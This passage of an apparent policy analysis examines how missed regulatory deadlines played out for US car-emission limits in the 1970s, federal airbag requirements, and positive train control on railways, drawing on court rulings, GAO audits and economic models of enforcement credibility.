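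By March 1973 every carmaker still said that catalysts were not yet available to meet the 1975 limits, but Ford and General Motors were more optimistic than the rest and thought a limited introduction was feasible and desirable. Six cars from General Motors' latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles. Three met the limits at the end and two more came close, and the company's witness described "a very steep learning curve". Ruckelshaus found that the companies had kept open the option of putting catalysts on all their 1975 cars by committing money to plants and tools before the designs were final. Although the court later overturned his May 1972 refusal to delay the limits, it had kept the companies working for most of a year as if the original date might hold.

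Chrysler reported that up to 40 per cent of its catalysts had failed in tests. Yet one of the badly melted catalysts it submitted as evidence still removed 70 per cent of hydrocarbons and 90 per cent of carbon monoxide. Each year, Chrysler spent between a tenth and a sixth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors did, and about a third as much per dollar of sales.

In September 1972 Chrysler committed itself to buying catalysts from Universal Oil Products, although it had never tested that firm's version of the chosen catalyst in a vehicle. All nine of its long-distance test cars for that type had used Engelhard's product. Engelhard's representatives testified that Chrysler had turned them down partly because of their outspoken evidence in 1972, and EPA subpoenaed six volumes of Chrysler's documents to investigate. Ruckelshaus concluded that the price difference, about $5 a car,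 was a dominant influence, but he could not establish whether Chrysler had also been punishing Engelhard.

Those minutes are better evidence than the testimony, because staff wrote them while they were choosing a catalyst, before anyone had questioned the choice. They show that the company accepted a risk of delay to save money, but they do not prove it was counting on relief. Relative to its market share, Chrysler spent about as much on emissions research as American Motors, and Ruckelshaus thought smaller firms might simply find such research harder to afford.

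He nevertheless found, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had met the good-faith condition. The condition was meant to deter weak efforts, but he was unwilling to impose the penalty because a finding of bad faith could have forced Chrysler to close in 1975, harming workers and suppliers who had done nothing wrong. Kleit's model predicts this kind of outcome, where the least prepared company gets relief because enforcement would do the most damage there.

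The records show less of the collective holding back that Yao's model describes. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that a 1969 antitrust settlement barred carmakers from sharing emissions research, so nobody knew how far the technology had come until EPA held hearings between 1972 and 1975. Once officials could compare General Motors' results with Chrysler's, carmakers found it much harder to plead ignorance together. The hearings give little support to Puller's model either. Ford, which the judges thought was ahead, asked for a suspension because customers would not reward it for a cleaner car, and the pressure to keep the rule came from a supplier.

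Some foreign cars met the 1975 limits. Every Honda that EPA tested did so easily, with an engine that burned fuel more cleanly and did not need a catalyst. Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazdas, met them with a rotary engine that used 15 to 17 per cent more fuel than a conventional one. These results proved that clean cars were possible, but not that Detroit could build ten million of them by 1975. Ruckelshaus estimated that converting the other manufacturers' factories to Honda's system would take considerably more than five years.

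He also thought that many 1975 cars could probably have met the limits if the companies had started developing other engines early in 1971, though he admitted that this was hindsight. By 1973 it was largely true that Detroit could not switch engines in time, partly because the companies had chosen not to start that work two years earlier.

Catalysts arrived on time. Dexter reports that most new passenger cars sold in the United States had them from the 1975 model year, although Ruckelshaus had set national limits that he expected most models to meet without them. The fear that production would break down therefore looks exaggerated. This doesn't show whether the same cars could have met the original limits, which allowed less than a quarter as much carbon monoxide as the interim ones.

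### The interim limits outlast their year

Senator Jennings Randolph, who chaired the Senate Committee on Public Works, told Ruckelshaus in April 1973 that there could be no further postponement. The agency had used up its power to suspend the 1975 limits, but Congress could still change the law. That same week, carmakers were starting a campaign to persuade Congress to weaken the standards, according to a *Wall Street Journal* editorial in the committee's hearing volume.

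Congress amended the law in 1977, and Resources reported that the amendments extended the limits then in force for two more years. EPA could waive the stricter carbon monoxide limit due in 1981 if doing so served the national interest and did not endanger health.

Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues list the federal limits by model year in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*. Ruckelshaus had set national limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide for 1975 models only, but they lasted through the 1979 models. The original hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams took effect in 1980, five years late. The carbon monoxide limit fell to 7.0 grams that year and to the original 3.4 in 1981, six years late. The original nitrogen oxide limit took far longer. The 1970 Act had led to a limit of 0.4 grams for 1976 models, but the limit for 1981 was 1.0. Officials began phasing in the 0.4 limit only in 1994, over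 three model years.

Technology alone does not explain that last delay well. In 1976 a Volvo met the toughest limits originally set for that year, including the one for nitrogen oxides, using a three-way catalyst, which treats all three pollutants at once. Volvo had been the first company to ask for a suspension. But by the mid-1970s Swedish wages and a rising currency were hurting its American sales, and it turned to new technology to defend them. Early in 1975, a General Motors vice-president had called the system "a theoretical possibility". By 1978 General Motors was planning to put it on all its 1981 cars.

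Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit a year after one manufacturer had met it. But that manufacturer sold small cars, and by September 1978 the system had still not been adapted to the six- and eight-cylinder engines common in America. The system also needed platinum-group metals, whose main reserves were in South Africa and the Soviet Union.

The health evidence for the limit had also weakened. In April 1973 EPA told Muskie that its main study of nitrogen dioxide, which followed schoolchildren in Chattanooga, had used a measuring method that proved unreliable. A first re-analysis suggested that harm began at a somewhat higher concentration. EPA wanted to keep its air-quality standard until it had finished the review, but Ruckelshaus had already asked Congress to consider relaxing the limit for cars. A deadline can move because the original target looks less necessary, so counting every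 missed date as a failure would be misleading.

### Did the unrealistic date help?

*Do Impossible Regulatory Deadlines Cause Faster Progress?*, by the law professor Daniel Farber on Legal Planet, was prompted by proposals to make the US electricity grid carbon-free in ten years. Early environmental laws were full of deadlines that nobody met, yet pollution fell dramatically. Farber suggests that industry may at first have taken the deadlines seriously and tried hard to comply. Later, when everyone knew that the deadlines could move, industry still had to ask for relief, because the original deadline stood unless Congress acted. Supporters of regulation could therefore demand further progress in return for more time.

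The 1973 decision fits Farber's argument well. The carmakers got an extra year, and in exchange they had to cut emissions to about half the 1974 limits and put catalysts on cars for California. Farber's bargain worked here because Congress had set the terms in advance, so nobody had to negotiate them. The 1970 Act required any suspension to come with the strictest interim standard that available technology could achieve, taking account of cost.

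The 1977 bargain was weaker. Congress added its cost-based penalties for some polluters and let states other than California adopt stricter car standards if they gave the industry two years' notice. But it also gave carmakers several more years to comply and a looser nitrogen oxide limit. Congress could set any terms it liked, and by then the industry had much more to gain from asking it for relief.

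Farber has doubts, because this was not a controlled experiment and California has cut carbon emissions with ambitious but attainable targets, which it had so far met on time. He also warns that impossible deadlines may lead people to treat legal requirements as guidelines, as they do speed limits, and may encourage officials to cut corners on procedure. He is inclined to oppose knowingly passing unworkable laws.

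Jacobsen and colleagues find that emissions per mile from new American cars and light trucks have fallen by more than 99 per cent since regulation began in the 1960s. Average carbon monoxide emissions dropped from 83 grams per mile to half a gram in 2020. The researchers attribute between half and all of the decline to exhaust standards.

Part of their evidence comes from California, which began regulating hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1966, two years before the federal government. Emissions of both fell first in California and then in the rest of the country, while emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide, which nobody yet regulated, did not fall. Their preferred estimate for this period is that making a standard 10 per cent stricter lowers emissions by about 8 per cent.

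This is strong evidence that standards work, but it is much less informative about unrealistic deadlines, because the statistical comparisons cover models from 1957 to 1971 and from 1982 onwards, leaving out the years of the disputed deadlines. For those years, Jacobsen and colleagues rely mainly on the fact that emissions fell sharply when the limits tightened in 1975. In their model, stricter rules for new cars lead owners to keep used ones longer, which supports the court's concern about old cars. Even so, they estimate that introducing a later set of standards, which began in 2004, one year earlier would have been worth $20 billion to $30 billion. That figure does not apply to the 1970s, but it suggests that a year's delay can be expensive.

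How much the slippage mattered depends on the comparison. The interim limits of 1975 were about 83 per cent below uncontrolled levels for both hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, compared with roughly 95 per cent for the original limits. Most of the promised cut therefore came in the promised year, but a new car in 1978 could still legally emit more than four times as much carbon monoxide as the 1970 Act's original limit would have allowed.

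The fairest comparison may be between Congress's earlier deadline and the 1980 date that carmakers had accepted at the White House. The original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect in 1980 and 1981, so the earlier deadline did not bring them into force before 1980. But a 1980 deadline would have given companies little reason to build catalyst plants in 1973, and American drivers might have waited several more years for the cars they could buy in 1975.

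## The same carmakers under two agencies: emission controls and airbags

While American carmakers were arguing with EPA about catalysts, they were also arguing about airbags with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which was responsible for crash protection. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, describe the two disputes as close to an ideal natural experiment. The same companies faced two technology-forcing rules in the same decade, each under an agency created in 1970. Catalysts reached most new cars in 1975, although the full emission limits came years later. The first airbag deadline was July 1973, but airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until September 1997.

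### How the airbag date moved

American cars had to have seat belts from the late 1960s, but most people did not wear them. The government therefore moved to require passive restraints, which protect people in a crash even if they do nothing. These include airbags and automatic belts, which move into place when the door closes. At first only airbags could meet the rule.

The D.C. Circuit counted about 60 notices, hearings and amendments between 1969 and 1981 in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982). The table below lists the main decisions. The earliest and latest dates come from Lee and colleagues, those from 1972 to 1981 from the D.C. Circuit, and the 1984 schedule from the Justice Department's Supreme Court brief in *State of New York v. Elizabeth Dole*.

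| Decision | Compliance date it set | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1 July 1973 for front seats; 1 July 1974 for all seats | NHTSA's predecessor |
| February 1972 | 15 August 1975 for full passive protection | NHTSA |
| 1975 | 31 August 1976 | NHTSA |
| December 1976 | None (suspension) | Transportation Secretary William Coleman |
| July 1977 | September 1981 for large cars; September 1983 for all cars | Secretary Brock Adams |
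| April 1981 | September 1982 for large cars | NHTSA, under Secretary Andrew Lewis |
| October 1981 | None (repeal) | NHTSA, under Lewis |
| July 1984 | 10 per cent of cars from September 1986, rising to all cars from September 1989 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole |
| 1991 | 1 September 1997 for airbags in all cars | Congress |

The first postponement followed pressure from the White House. Ford Motor Company favoured a cheaper device, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. NHTSA opposed it and ruled in 1971 that such devices were not passive. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, report that the agency nevertheless proposed the interlock as an option that October, after President Nixon met Ford officials. The 1972 rule let carmakers use it until August 1975.

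The next delay was partly the government's fault. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted that the evidence supported passive restraints but ruled that NHTSA's test procedures lacked the objectivity the law required. Most carmakers meanwhile chose the interlock, which drivers hated, and Congress banned it in October 1974. Congress also gave itself a veto over any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than seat belts. NHTSA moved the date to August 1976 and stressed that the postponement was for only one year.

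In December 1976 Coleman suspended the requirement indefinitely and proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars instead. His official reason was that he expected the public to resist passive restraints, not that they were unready. He found them technologically and economically feasible.

Adams replaced Coleman within weeks and soon restored the requirement. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. But the first cars did not have to comply until about seven months after the next presidential inauguration. Lewis, President Reagan's transportation secretary, reopened the rule about a month after taking office, citing high unemployment and the carmakers' losses. The White House announced a one-year delay in April 1981 as part of an economic recovery package, and NHTSA repealed the requirement in October.

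By then the carmakers had spent a substantial part of the $550 million they needed to invest in production. Kleit's model predicts relief for firms that have prepared too little, and these firms had prepared. An election and a slump in car sales therefore explain this retreat better than the model does. The model does help explain why the rule was weak, since by 1981 carmakers had little reason to doubt that a president could overrule the agency.

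### What the Supreme Court protected

NHTSA defended the repeal by pointing to the carmakers' plans. In 1977 it had assumed that 60 per cent of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 the companies planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and owners could easily and permanently detach most of these belts. The agency concluded that it could no longer count on a significant safety benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion to implement.

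NHTSA had allowed detachable belts in 1974 at a manufacturer's suggestion, on condition that an interlock and a buzzer discouraged people from leaving them unfastened. When Congress banned those devices, NHTSA dropped the condition but still allowed the belts. Carmakers could then meet the rule with belts that achieved little, and the government cited that choice as its reason for abandoning the rule.

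State Farm, a car insurer, challenged the repeal. Justice White (1983) wrote for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* that the repeal was arbitrary. NHTSA had not discussed requiring airbags, the obvious option to consider if detachable belts would not work. All nine justices agreed on this point, and five also held that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. In surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits, 84 per cent of people used automatic belts and 34 per cent used manual ones, although the cars with automatic belts had an interlock that stopped them from starting if the belt was unfastened.

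The four other justices said the agency's change of view seemed related to the election of a new president, which they considered a perfectly reasonable basis for reappraising a rule. Their argument matters for any deadline an agency sets, because a date that no later government can reconsider is more credible but also takes the decision away from voters.

The ruling preserved the requirement but not its deadline. White noted that NHTSA could lawfully have suspended or delayed the rule while it studied an airbag mandate. In October 1982, the agency had told the appeals court, based on manufacturers' statements, that carmakers could not practicably comply before September 1985. Dole's 1984 rule gave them until September 1986 to equip the first tenth of their cars.

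Her rule also made two concessions. During the phase-in, a car that protected its driver with an airbag or another non-belt device counted as one and a half cars towards the manufacturer's quota. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable seat-belt laws by April 1989. That never happened, and the standard still required passive restraints when Congress turned to airbags in 1991.

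### The power to postpone

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that politics and the regulatory process, not differences in the two technologies' complexity or cost, explain why catalysts succeeded much sooner than airbags. In Lee and colleagues' summary, EPA was the more credible enforcer because it needed an Act of Congress to delay its standards, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own. EPA needed Congress only after it had used up its one-year suspension.

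The airbag record fits this argument because the transportation department made every postponement in the table without needing a vote in Congress. Carmakers who wanted more time from NHTSA had to persuade only the current secretary or the White House, and the next secretary could reverse a refusal.

But the two agencies also differed in what they could demand during a delay. EPA had to set strict interim limits when it suspended the deadline, whereas Coleman's suspension let manufacturers keep fitting ordinary seat belts. Interim standards might explain much of the difference in results, even if carmakers had thought both deadlines equally likely to be postponed.

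Limiting an agency's power can also make its threats less believable. Gerard and Lave's study of emission controls, *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005), suggests that Chrysler may have held back research spending because it did not expect enforcement, given how few administrative options Congress had left EPA (as described by Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008, quoted in *Regulator credibility*). If a regulator can only give a carmaker another year or shut it down, a shutdown may seem unlikely.

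Congress did not reliably support airbags either. In 1979 the House voted overwhelmingly to stop NHTSA from spending money on a restraint standard unless buyers could choose manual belts. The next year, according to the D.C. Circuit, majorities in both houses supported a bill to require some installation of airbags, but it failed. If Congress alone had been able to change the 1973 date, it might have kept the date longer than the secretaries did, or it might have abolished the requirement in 1974 along with the interlock.

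### What the patent records add

Gerard and Lave's argument depends on their judgement that carmakers could have developed both technologies in time. Lee and colleagues object that introducing a device does not show that an industry has mastered it, especially when suppliers and carmakers must develop it together. General Motors, for example, put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets for field tests in the 1973 model year and ordered 100,000 sets of sensors from Eaton. It offered airbags as an option on some models from 1974 to 1976, but sold only about 10,000. This showed that the device could go on sale, but it gave the industry little experience of making airbags for every car.

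Lee and colleagues counted firms' successful US patent applications, 2,108 for emission controls and 6,357 for safety equipment. Their study focuses on 1970 to 1998, though some estimates use a few earlier and later years. They measured the strictness of regulation by the estimated cost of the required equipment one year earlier. After adjusting for this and for the total number of car patents, they also estimated whether patenting was unusually high or low in each year.

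| Patents | Change associated with 10 per cent higher equipment cost | Years unusually high or low |
|---|---|---|
| All safety equipment | About 3.5 per cent more | High 1971–73; low in most years 1976–88 |
| Airbags | About 9 per cent more | High 1971–73; low 1974–88 |
| Seat belts | No clear change | High in most years 1972–80 |
| All emission controls | No clear change | High 1971–79 and 1990–97 |

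The result for emission controls is surprising, because regulation clearly pushed carmakers towards catalysts. Lee and colleagues point out that their estimate averages over the whole period, including the 1980s, when the government added no major new exhaust limits. They regard the high patenting of the 1970s and 1990s as better evidence that regulation encouraged invention.

The measure of strictness has a more basic problem, because it records what carmakers fitted rather than what the law might come to require. A postponed airbag rule added nothing to the cost of a car, so the measure treats it much like having no rule. Costs then rose when companies began fitting airbags, whatever their reasons. Lee and colleagues read the airbag result as evidence against the earlier view that consumer demand was the main reason airbags returned in the late 1980s, but their cost measure cannot settle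 that question. When Chrysler made airbags standard in all its domestic cars in 1988, buyers were more willing to pay for safety, and Dole's rule also rewarded carmakers for fitting airbags.

The yearly pattern is more useful. Airbag patenting was highest in 1971, two years before the first compliance date, and fell below its baseline in 1974, once carmakers had the interlock as an alternative. By 1983, after the adjustments, it was less than a tenth of the baseline. Seat-belt patenting stayed high through most of the 1970s, and emission-control patenting peaked in 1976. Inventors seem to have worked on whatever the next deadline was likely to require. This supports Gerard and Lave, although the data come from their critics. But the yearly effects also reflect everything else that changed, including General Motors' poor airbag sales. Lee and colleagues' objection also remains largely untested,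 because patent counts do not measure how well suppliers and carmakers worked together.

### Differences the comparison cannot remove

Drivers rarely notice a catalyst, but they had to use interlocks and automatic belts, and many distrusted airbags. Dole declined to require airbags in every car partly for this reason. She also cited their cost, which her department put at $320 a car and manufacturers at $800, and doubts about how well they worked in small cars and for children sitting out of position. The worry about children was well founded, and in 1998 Congress called for airbags that were less dangerous to infants and children.

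Officials also had a cheap alternative to airbags. Seat belts could save many of the same lives if people wore them, so Dole offered to drop her requirement if enough states passed seat belt laws. Officials had no comparably cheap way to clean up exhaust gases.

The courts also treated the two rules differently. Congress had written the 90 per cent emission cut into law, and as one court put it, "No administrative procedure test applies to an Act of Congress." The judges in *International Harvester* could therefore review EPA's refusal to suspend the limits, but not whether the target was wise. NHTSA had to defend the airbag requirement itself. Mashaw and Harfst attribute much of the agency's retreat from rulemaking to this kind of review. NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978, and judges demanded real-world evidence for technologies that hardly anyone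 yet used. Because Congress both wrote the emission target and controlled any long extension, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

Two cases with this many differences support only a fairly narrow conclusion about who should be able to extend a deadline. An unlimited power to postpone is risky when it belongs to a department whose head changes with the president, particularly if the deadline falls after the next election. EPA's narrower power kept more of the pressure on carmakers. The evidence that a legislature will hold firm is weaker, since Congress postponed the emission limits in 1977. Its 1991 airbag law is not much of a test either. Airbags were already in widespread use by then, as Mashaw and Harfst note, so carmakers mainly had to finish what they had started to meet the 1997 deadline.

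## Government audits: positive train control, 2008 to 2020

Positive train control (PTC) is a harder test of whether a legislature will keep to its own deadline. In 2008, before most of the equipment existed, Congress passed a law requiring railways to install PTC by a set date, and it gave the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) no general power to move that date. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported on the railways' progress at least eight times between 2010 and 2020, so outsiders were checking the work well before the first deadline.

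### What the railways had to build

PTC has to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering a stretch of track where people are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

The large freight railways chose a system in which computers in a central office, known as the back office, prepare each journey by sending the locomotive's computer a map of the track, the speed limits and the stretch of line the train may use. Once the train is moving, the locomotive finds its position by satellite, and trackside equipment reports signals and switch settings by radio. The onboard computer continually recalculates the distance the train needs to stop. It warns the driver when the train must soon brake, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Amtrak's system between Washington and Boston does the same job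 but finds the train's position from devices in the track. GAO counted more than 20 major components, many of them first-generation designs.

Railways run trains on each other's track, so the law also required their systems to work together. The industry calls the track's owner the host and the visiting railway the tenant. A tenant that had equipped all its locomotives could still end up running unprotected trains because its host was late.

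### Seven years to the first deadline

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, first recommended a study of automatic train control after a collision in Connecticut killed four people in 1969. Regulators hesitated for decades, and in 2004 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) told Congress that positive train control (PTC) cost more than its direct safety benefits were worth, although it expected the price to fall. This history comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a briefing for lawmakers last updated in September 2018.

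On 12 September 2008 a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, missed a red signal while texting and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The crash sped up a bill already before Congress, and the PTC requirement became law 34 days later. The requirement covered main lines with regular passenger trains, and busy freight lines that carried chemicals poisonous to inhale.

| Date | Event |
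|---|---|
| October 2008 | Congress requires PTC by 31 December 2015 |
| April 2010 | Railways' implementation plans fall due |
| August 2012 | FRA warns Congress that the railways will probably not finish on time |
| August 2013 | GAO finds that most of the railways it reviewed expect to be late |
| October 2015 | Congress moves the date to 31 December 2018, with up to two more years for railways that meet set conditions |
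| End of 2018 | Four commuter railways have finished; nearly all the others receive an extension |
| December 2020 | FRA announces that PTC is operating on all required route miles |

Congress nearly postponed the PTC deadline in 2012. The Senate passed a bill that would have let officials extend it a year at a time, until the end of 2018, for railways that had made a good-faith effort. A House committee approved a postponement to the end of 2020. The final transport law left the deadline unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. But railways could see in those bills, more than three years before the deadline, the same two dates that Congress eventually granted. In Kleit's terms, the industry had good reason by then to think relief likely.

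### What the railways told the auditors

For its September 2015 audit, GAO interviewed 29 railways: the four largest freight companies, 13 commuter lines and 12 smaller freight railways. Twenty expected to finish between one and five years late, and three could give no date. Five expected to finish work on their own track and trains on time. One had an exemption because its trains ran slowly.

The auditors also asked about obstacles.

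| Problem affecting the work, or likely to | Railways naming it, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Testing whether the parts work together | 22 |
| FRA's testing, certification and approvals | 21 |
| Developing components, including the back office | 21 |
| Installing equipment | 19 |
| Making systems compatible with other railways' | 19 |
| Waiting for a large freight railway or Amtrak | 16 |
| Money | 11 |
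| Approval of radio towers | 8 |
| Radio spectrum | 7 |

These figures count complaints and don't measure how much delay each problem caused. GAO gave the railways a list of problems from its 2013 audit and asked which still applied. Of the 29 railways, 27 wanted Congress to extend the deadline, so they had an incentive to report problems. Their complaints are more persuasive where GAO could check them against dates, documents or officials.

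The evidence for the supplier problem is strong. In 2013 the industry expected a final version of the freight system's back-office server in 2014, but it was still in testing in September 2015. Only two companies made those servers, and two made the onboard computers. One small railway could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large freight company intervened. A commuter line reported that some prices had tripled. Another small railway found thousands of defects in tests, and faults in safety-critical software had interrupted trials on trains in service. The deadline itself probably made the shortage worse, since about 40 railways needed the same few suppliers at the same time.

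The railways and FRA share the blame for the delay over radio poles. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, learned that freight railways had put up about 10,000 poles without the required review of their effects on the environment and on historic and tribal sites, and asked them to stop. The FCC and the railways agreed on a quicker procedure in 2014, but the railways said they had lost at least a year. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Railroads, Shippers, Labor, and Retailers Agree that the Positive Train Control Deadline Needs An Extension* (2015) lists this among the delays that federal agencies caused. However, the railways had skipped the review, and FRA had not foreseen the problem. By April 2015 the railways had submitted papers for only about 40 per cent of the poles, and the FCC could handle more than they were sending.

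FRA's approvals had delayed fewer railways than the table suggests. A safety plan could exceed 5,000 pages, and FRA, with 13 technical staff, took about seven months to review the first one. But by late July 2015 it had received only two final plans and had no backlog. The railways were mostly worried that one would form later.

None of the four largest freight companies called money an obstacle, but five of the 13 commuter lines did, and they argued that repairs to bridges and other basic equipment came first. One had received bids four times as high as its own estimate. A small freight railway estimated its cost at $32 million, as much as it normally invested in ten years. Of the four commuter lines that expected to finish on time, three had received state or federal help.

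GAO was most critical of FRA's monitoring. Railways' annual reports often left out the obstacles that regulations required them to describe. The railways' official schedules dated from 2010. In October 2012 railways asked whether FRA could approve a plan that missed the legal deadline, and FRA offered approval on condition that Congress later changed the law. By the time of the audit, no railway had updated its plan to show a late finish. FRA had therefore spent years comparing progress with timetables that hardly anyone believed, and it did not set up a team to track individual railways until May 2015.

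It is harder to say how many railways started late because they expected relief. Unlike Kleit's firm, the freight companies clearly did not just do nothing and wait for a pardon. The number of their locomotives with at least some PTC equipment rose from 2,623 in 2011 to 13,110 at the end of 2014, more than half the fleet that needed it. The industry had spent $5.7 billion by 2015, according to Transport Topics' *FRA Says it Will Levy Fines for PTC Violations, Effective Jan. 1*. But a railway can spend billions and still spend more slowly than it would if it believed the deadline would hold. To detect that, auditors would have to compare each year's budget with what the company's engineers had requested, but GAO's interviews were about obstacles.

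### Could anyone have complied?

A vice-president of the freight railway CSX told Congress that it was "simply not possible" to complete a nationwide system by the end of 2015. He was almost certainly right about the network as a whole. But his claim explains much less about how late each railway was, because similar companies gave GAO very different dates.

| Railway | Route miles | Locomotives and cab cars | Tenants | Expected finish, as of 2015 |
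|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF (freight) | 11,350 | 6,000 | 260 | December 2017 |
| Union Pacific (freight) | 21,009 | 6,532 | 204 | December 2018 |
| CSX (freight) | 11,067 | 3,900 | 79 | December 2020 |
| Norfolk Southern (freight) | 9,560 | 3,400 | 56 | December 2020 |
| Metrolink (Los Angeles) | 225 | 109 | 3 | December 2015 |
| SEPTA (Philadelphia) | 240 | 290 | 4 | December 2015 |
| Caltrain (San Francisco) | 52 | 67 | 4 | December 2015 |
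| Metro-North (New York) | 340 | 681 | 9 | December 2018 |
| MBTA (Boston) | 394 | 215 | 5 | December 2020 |

BNSF and CSX had about the same length of track to equip and were mainly installing the same system. BNSF had 50 percent more locomotives and more than three times as many tenant railroads, yet it expected to finish three years earlier. BNSF had the advantage of already running a forerunner of the system, but CSX had been developing its own version of PTC since 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service. Immature technology held back both companies, so it does not easily explain the three-year gap. Differences in priorities, management or spending are more plausible causes, though GAO did not investigate which.

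Metrolink had the strongest reason of any commuter line to hurry, because one of its trains had crashed at Chatsworth. Hart (2015), speaking for the NTSB that June, called it the first commuter railway to put PTC into service, in a trial on BNSF's track. It was the only one of the five early railways that used the freight companies' system, and it had to change suppliers after trouble with the server. The other four used different technology, and one of them told GAO that it expected to be on time for that reason. Using different technology was less practical for commuter lines whose trains ran mostly on freight track.

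The five forecasts turned out to be poor evidence that the date was achievable. By September 2015 Metrolink would say only that it was "cautiously optimistic". Caltrain had told GAO it would finish in December 2015, but in the summer of 2018 it had less than 90 per cent of its hardware in place. FRA thought it might not qualify for more time. In 2013 an FRA official named the Alaska Railroad as one of four railways that were perhaps on schedule, but in February 2020 it was on FRA's list of railways that might miss the final deadline.

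Railways also had little to gain from finishing early. One large freight company and the industry's trade association opposed extensions for individual railways because a company that started using PTC before its rivals would face the early technical problems alone and might lose capacity. The four largest freight companies all wanted the same extension for everyone. Unlike the leading firm in Puller's model, an early railway would have hurt itself, and it had no private advantage to protect because its trains and track had to work with everyone else's.

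### The warning that trains would stop

FRA's acting head, Feinberg (2015), told Congress in June that the agency was ready to punish late railways and could begin fining them on 1 January 2016. Her examples ranged from $2,500 for an unintentional failure to keep records to $25,000 for wilfully failing to complete installation on a section of track, and FRA could charge these fines per violation per day. It could also fine railways a daily maximum of $15,000 to $25,000 for each unequipped locomotive. At the lower figure, a company with 1,000 such locomotives could have owed $15 million a day.

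The railways had bigger worries than the fines. Senator John Thune, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, gave the fullest statement of their case in a September 2015 floor speech arguing for an extension. Railways had told him that their insurance would not cover an accident if they were knowingly breaking a safety law. Federal law also let workers refuse orders that violated safety rules, so crews could decline to run the trains. The board of Metra, the Chicago commuter railway with more than 70 million riders a year, had voted to shut down on 1 January if Congress did not act.

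Freight companies took different positions. BNSF told the federal regulator of railway business practices that passenger and freight trains might both stop running on all of its lines that required PTC. CSX told the same regulator that it was too early to say what it would do. Canadian Pacific wrote to Thune that it "cannot and will not" meet the deadline, and raised the question of how it could then operate legally.

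Freight railways normally have a legal duty to carry whatever customers reasonably ask them to, including dangerous chemicals. Thune asked the Surface Transportation Board, which oversees this duty, what legal or economic factors might lead railways to suspend service. Its chairman, Daniel Elliott, replied in a letter that the duty "is not absolute", that railways could sometimes suspend service for safety reasons, and that he could not predict whether the board would rule a suspension illegal (Surface Transportation Board, 2015).

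The penalty for missing the deadline was very hard to use. Fines alone would have cost the public little, but the PTC law also made it illegal to operate without the equipment, so the obvious way for a late railway to comply was to stop running trains. Much of the harm would then have fallen on commuters, farmers who needed ammonia for fertiliser, and water companies that needed chemicals for disinfection. Railways said they would have to start clearing those chemicals from the network weeks before the deadline, so Congress had to decide by the autumn.

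The punishment would also have fallen on railways that had done their part. Virginia Railway Express (2015), a commuter line outside Washington, told Thune that it had paid for all its equipment and done everything it could alone, but would probably still have to stop running trains. It owned none of the track that needed PTC and depended on three host railways.

Nobody can know how many trains would have stopped, because Congress did not test the warning. The freight companies had strong reasons to keep running, and Elliott observed that they would have to weigh the permanent loss of customers. They were also lobbying for more time, which gave them an interest in alarming Congress. But publicly owned commuter agencies gave similar warnings, and leniency from FRA would not have solved the problems with insurance and workers' rights. FRA could have charged small fines in January 2016, but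 it could not have ordered an insurer to pay. A law that charged railways for each day they were late, but let them keep running lawfully, would have been much easier to enforce.

### What changed after October 2015

When Congress extended the deadline, it replaced a single distant date with a series of nearer ones. Every railway had to file a new plan by 27 January 2016, with its own yearly targets for installing hardware, obtaining radio spectrum and training staff. FRA threatened to fine railways at least $5,000 a day for missing that filing date, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Warn Railroads About New Safety Deadline*. The law also required railways to report their progress every year. GAO records that FRA added monthly surveys in its November 2015 oversight plan, and that by 2018 FRA was collecting detailed reports every quarter. FRA published the results, so passengers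 and politicians could see which railways were behind.

In May 2017 FRA began writing to railways that risked missing the 2018 deadline and failing to qualify for an extension. It sent state governors copies of the letters about commuter lines. GAO reported in October 2018 that FRA's list of at-risk railways had shrunk, even though FRA had raised the standard for staying off it.

| Progress measured at the end of | Share of hardware needed to stay off the list | Railways on the list |
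|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 50 per cent | 17 |
| December 2017 | 80 per cent | 15 |
| March 2018 | 85 per cent | 12 |
| June 2018 | 90 per cent | 9 |

FRA also imposed fines in 2017 and 2018, mainly on passenger railways that had missed the hardware or spectrum targets in their own plans. These fines penalized missed steps rather than running trains, so a railway could pay and keep operating, and shutting down was no longer a plausible response. The shrinking list is consistent with the new system having worked, but suppliers' products were also maturing over the same years, and no group of railways stayed under the old rules for comparison.

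Hardware was easy to count, but schedules still left too little time for testing. In March 2018, GAO compared the plans of 29 commuter lines with the experience of the six already running trials on trains in regular service. Those six had taken an average of seven months to get from their first field tests to that stage, but FRA thought one to three years was more typical. Depending on which estimate was right, between seven and 14 lines had not left enough time for field testing, and between nine and 19 had not left enough for the back-office server. Six commuter lines had not begun equipping their locomotives by September 2017, nine years after Chatsworth. Even so, 16 of the 29 said they did not intend to ask for an extension.

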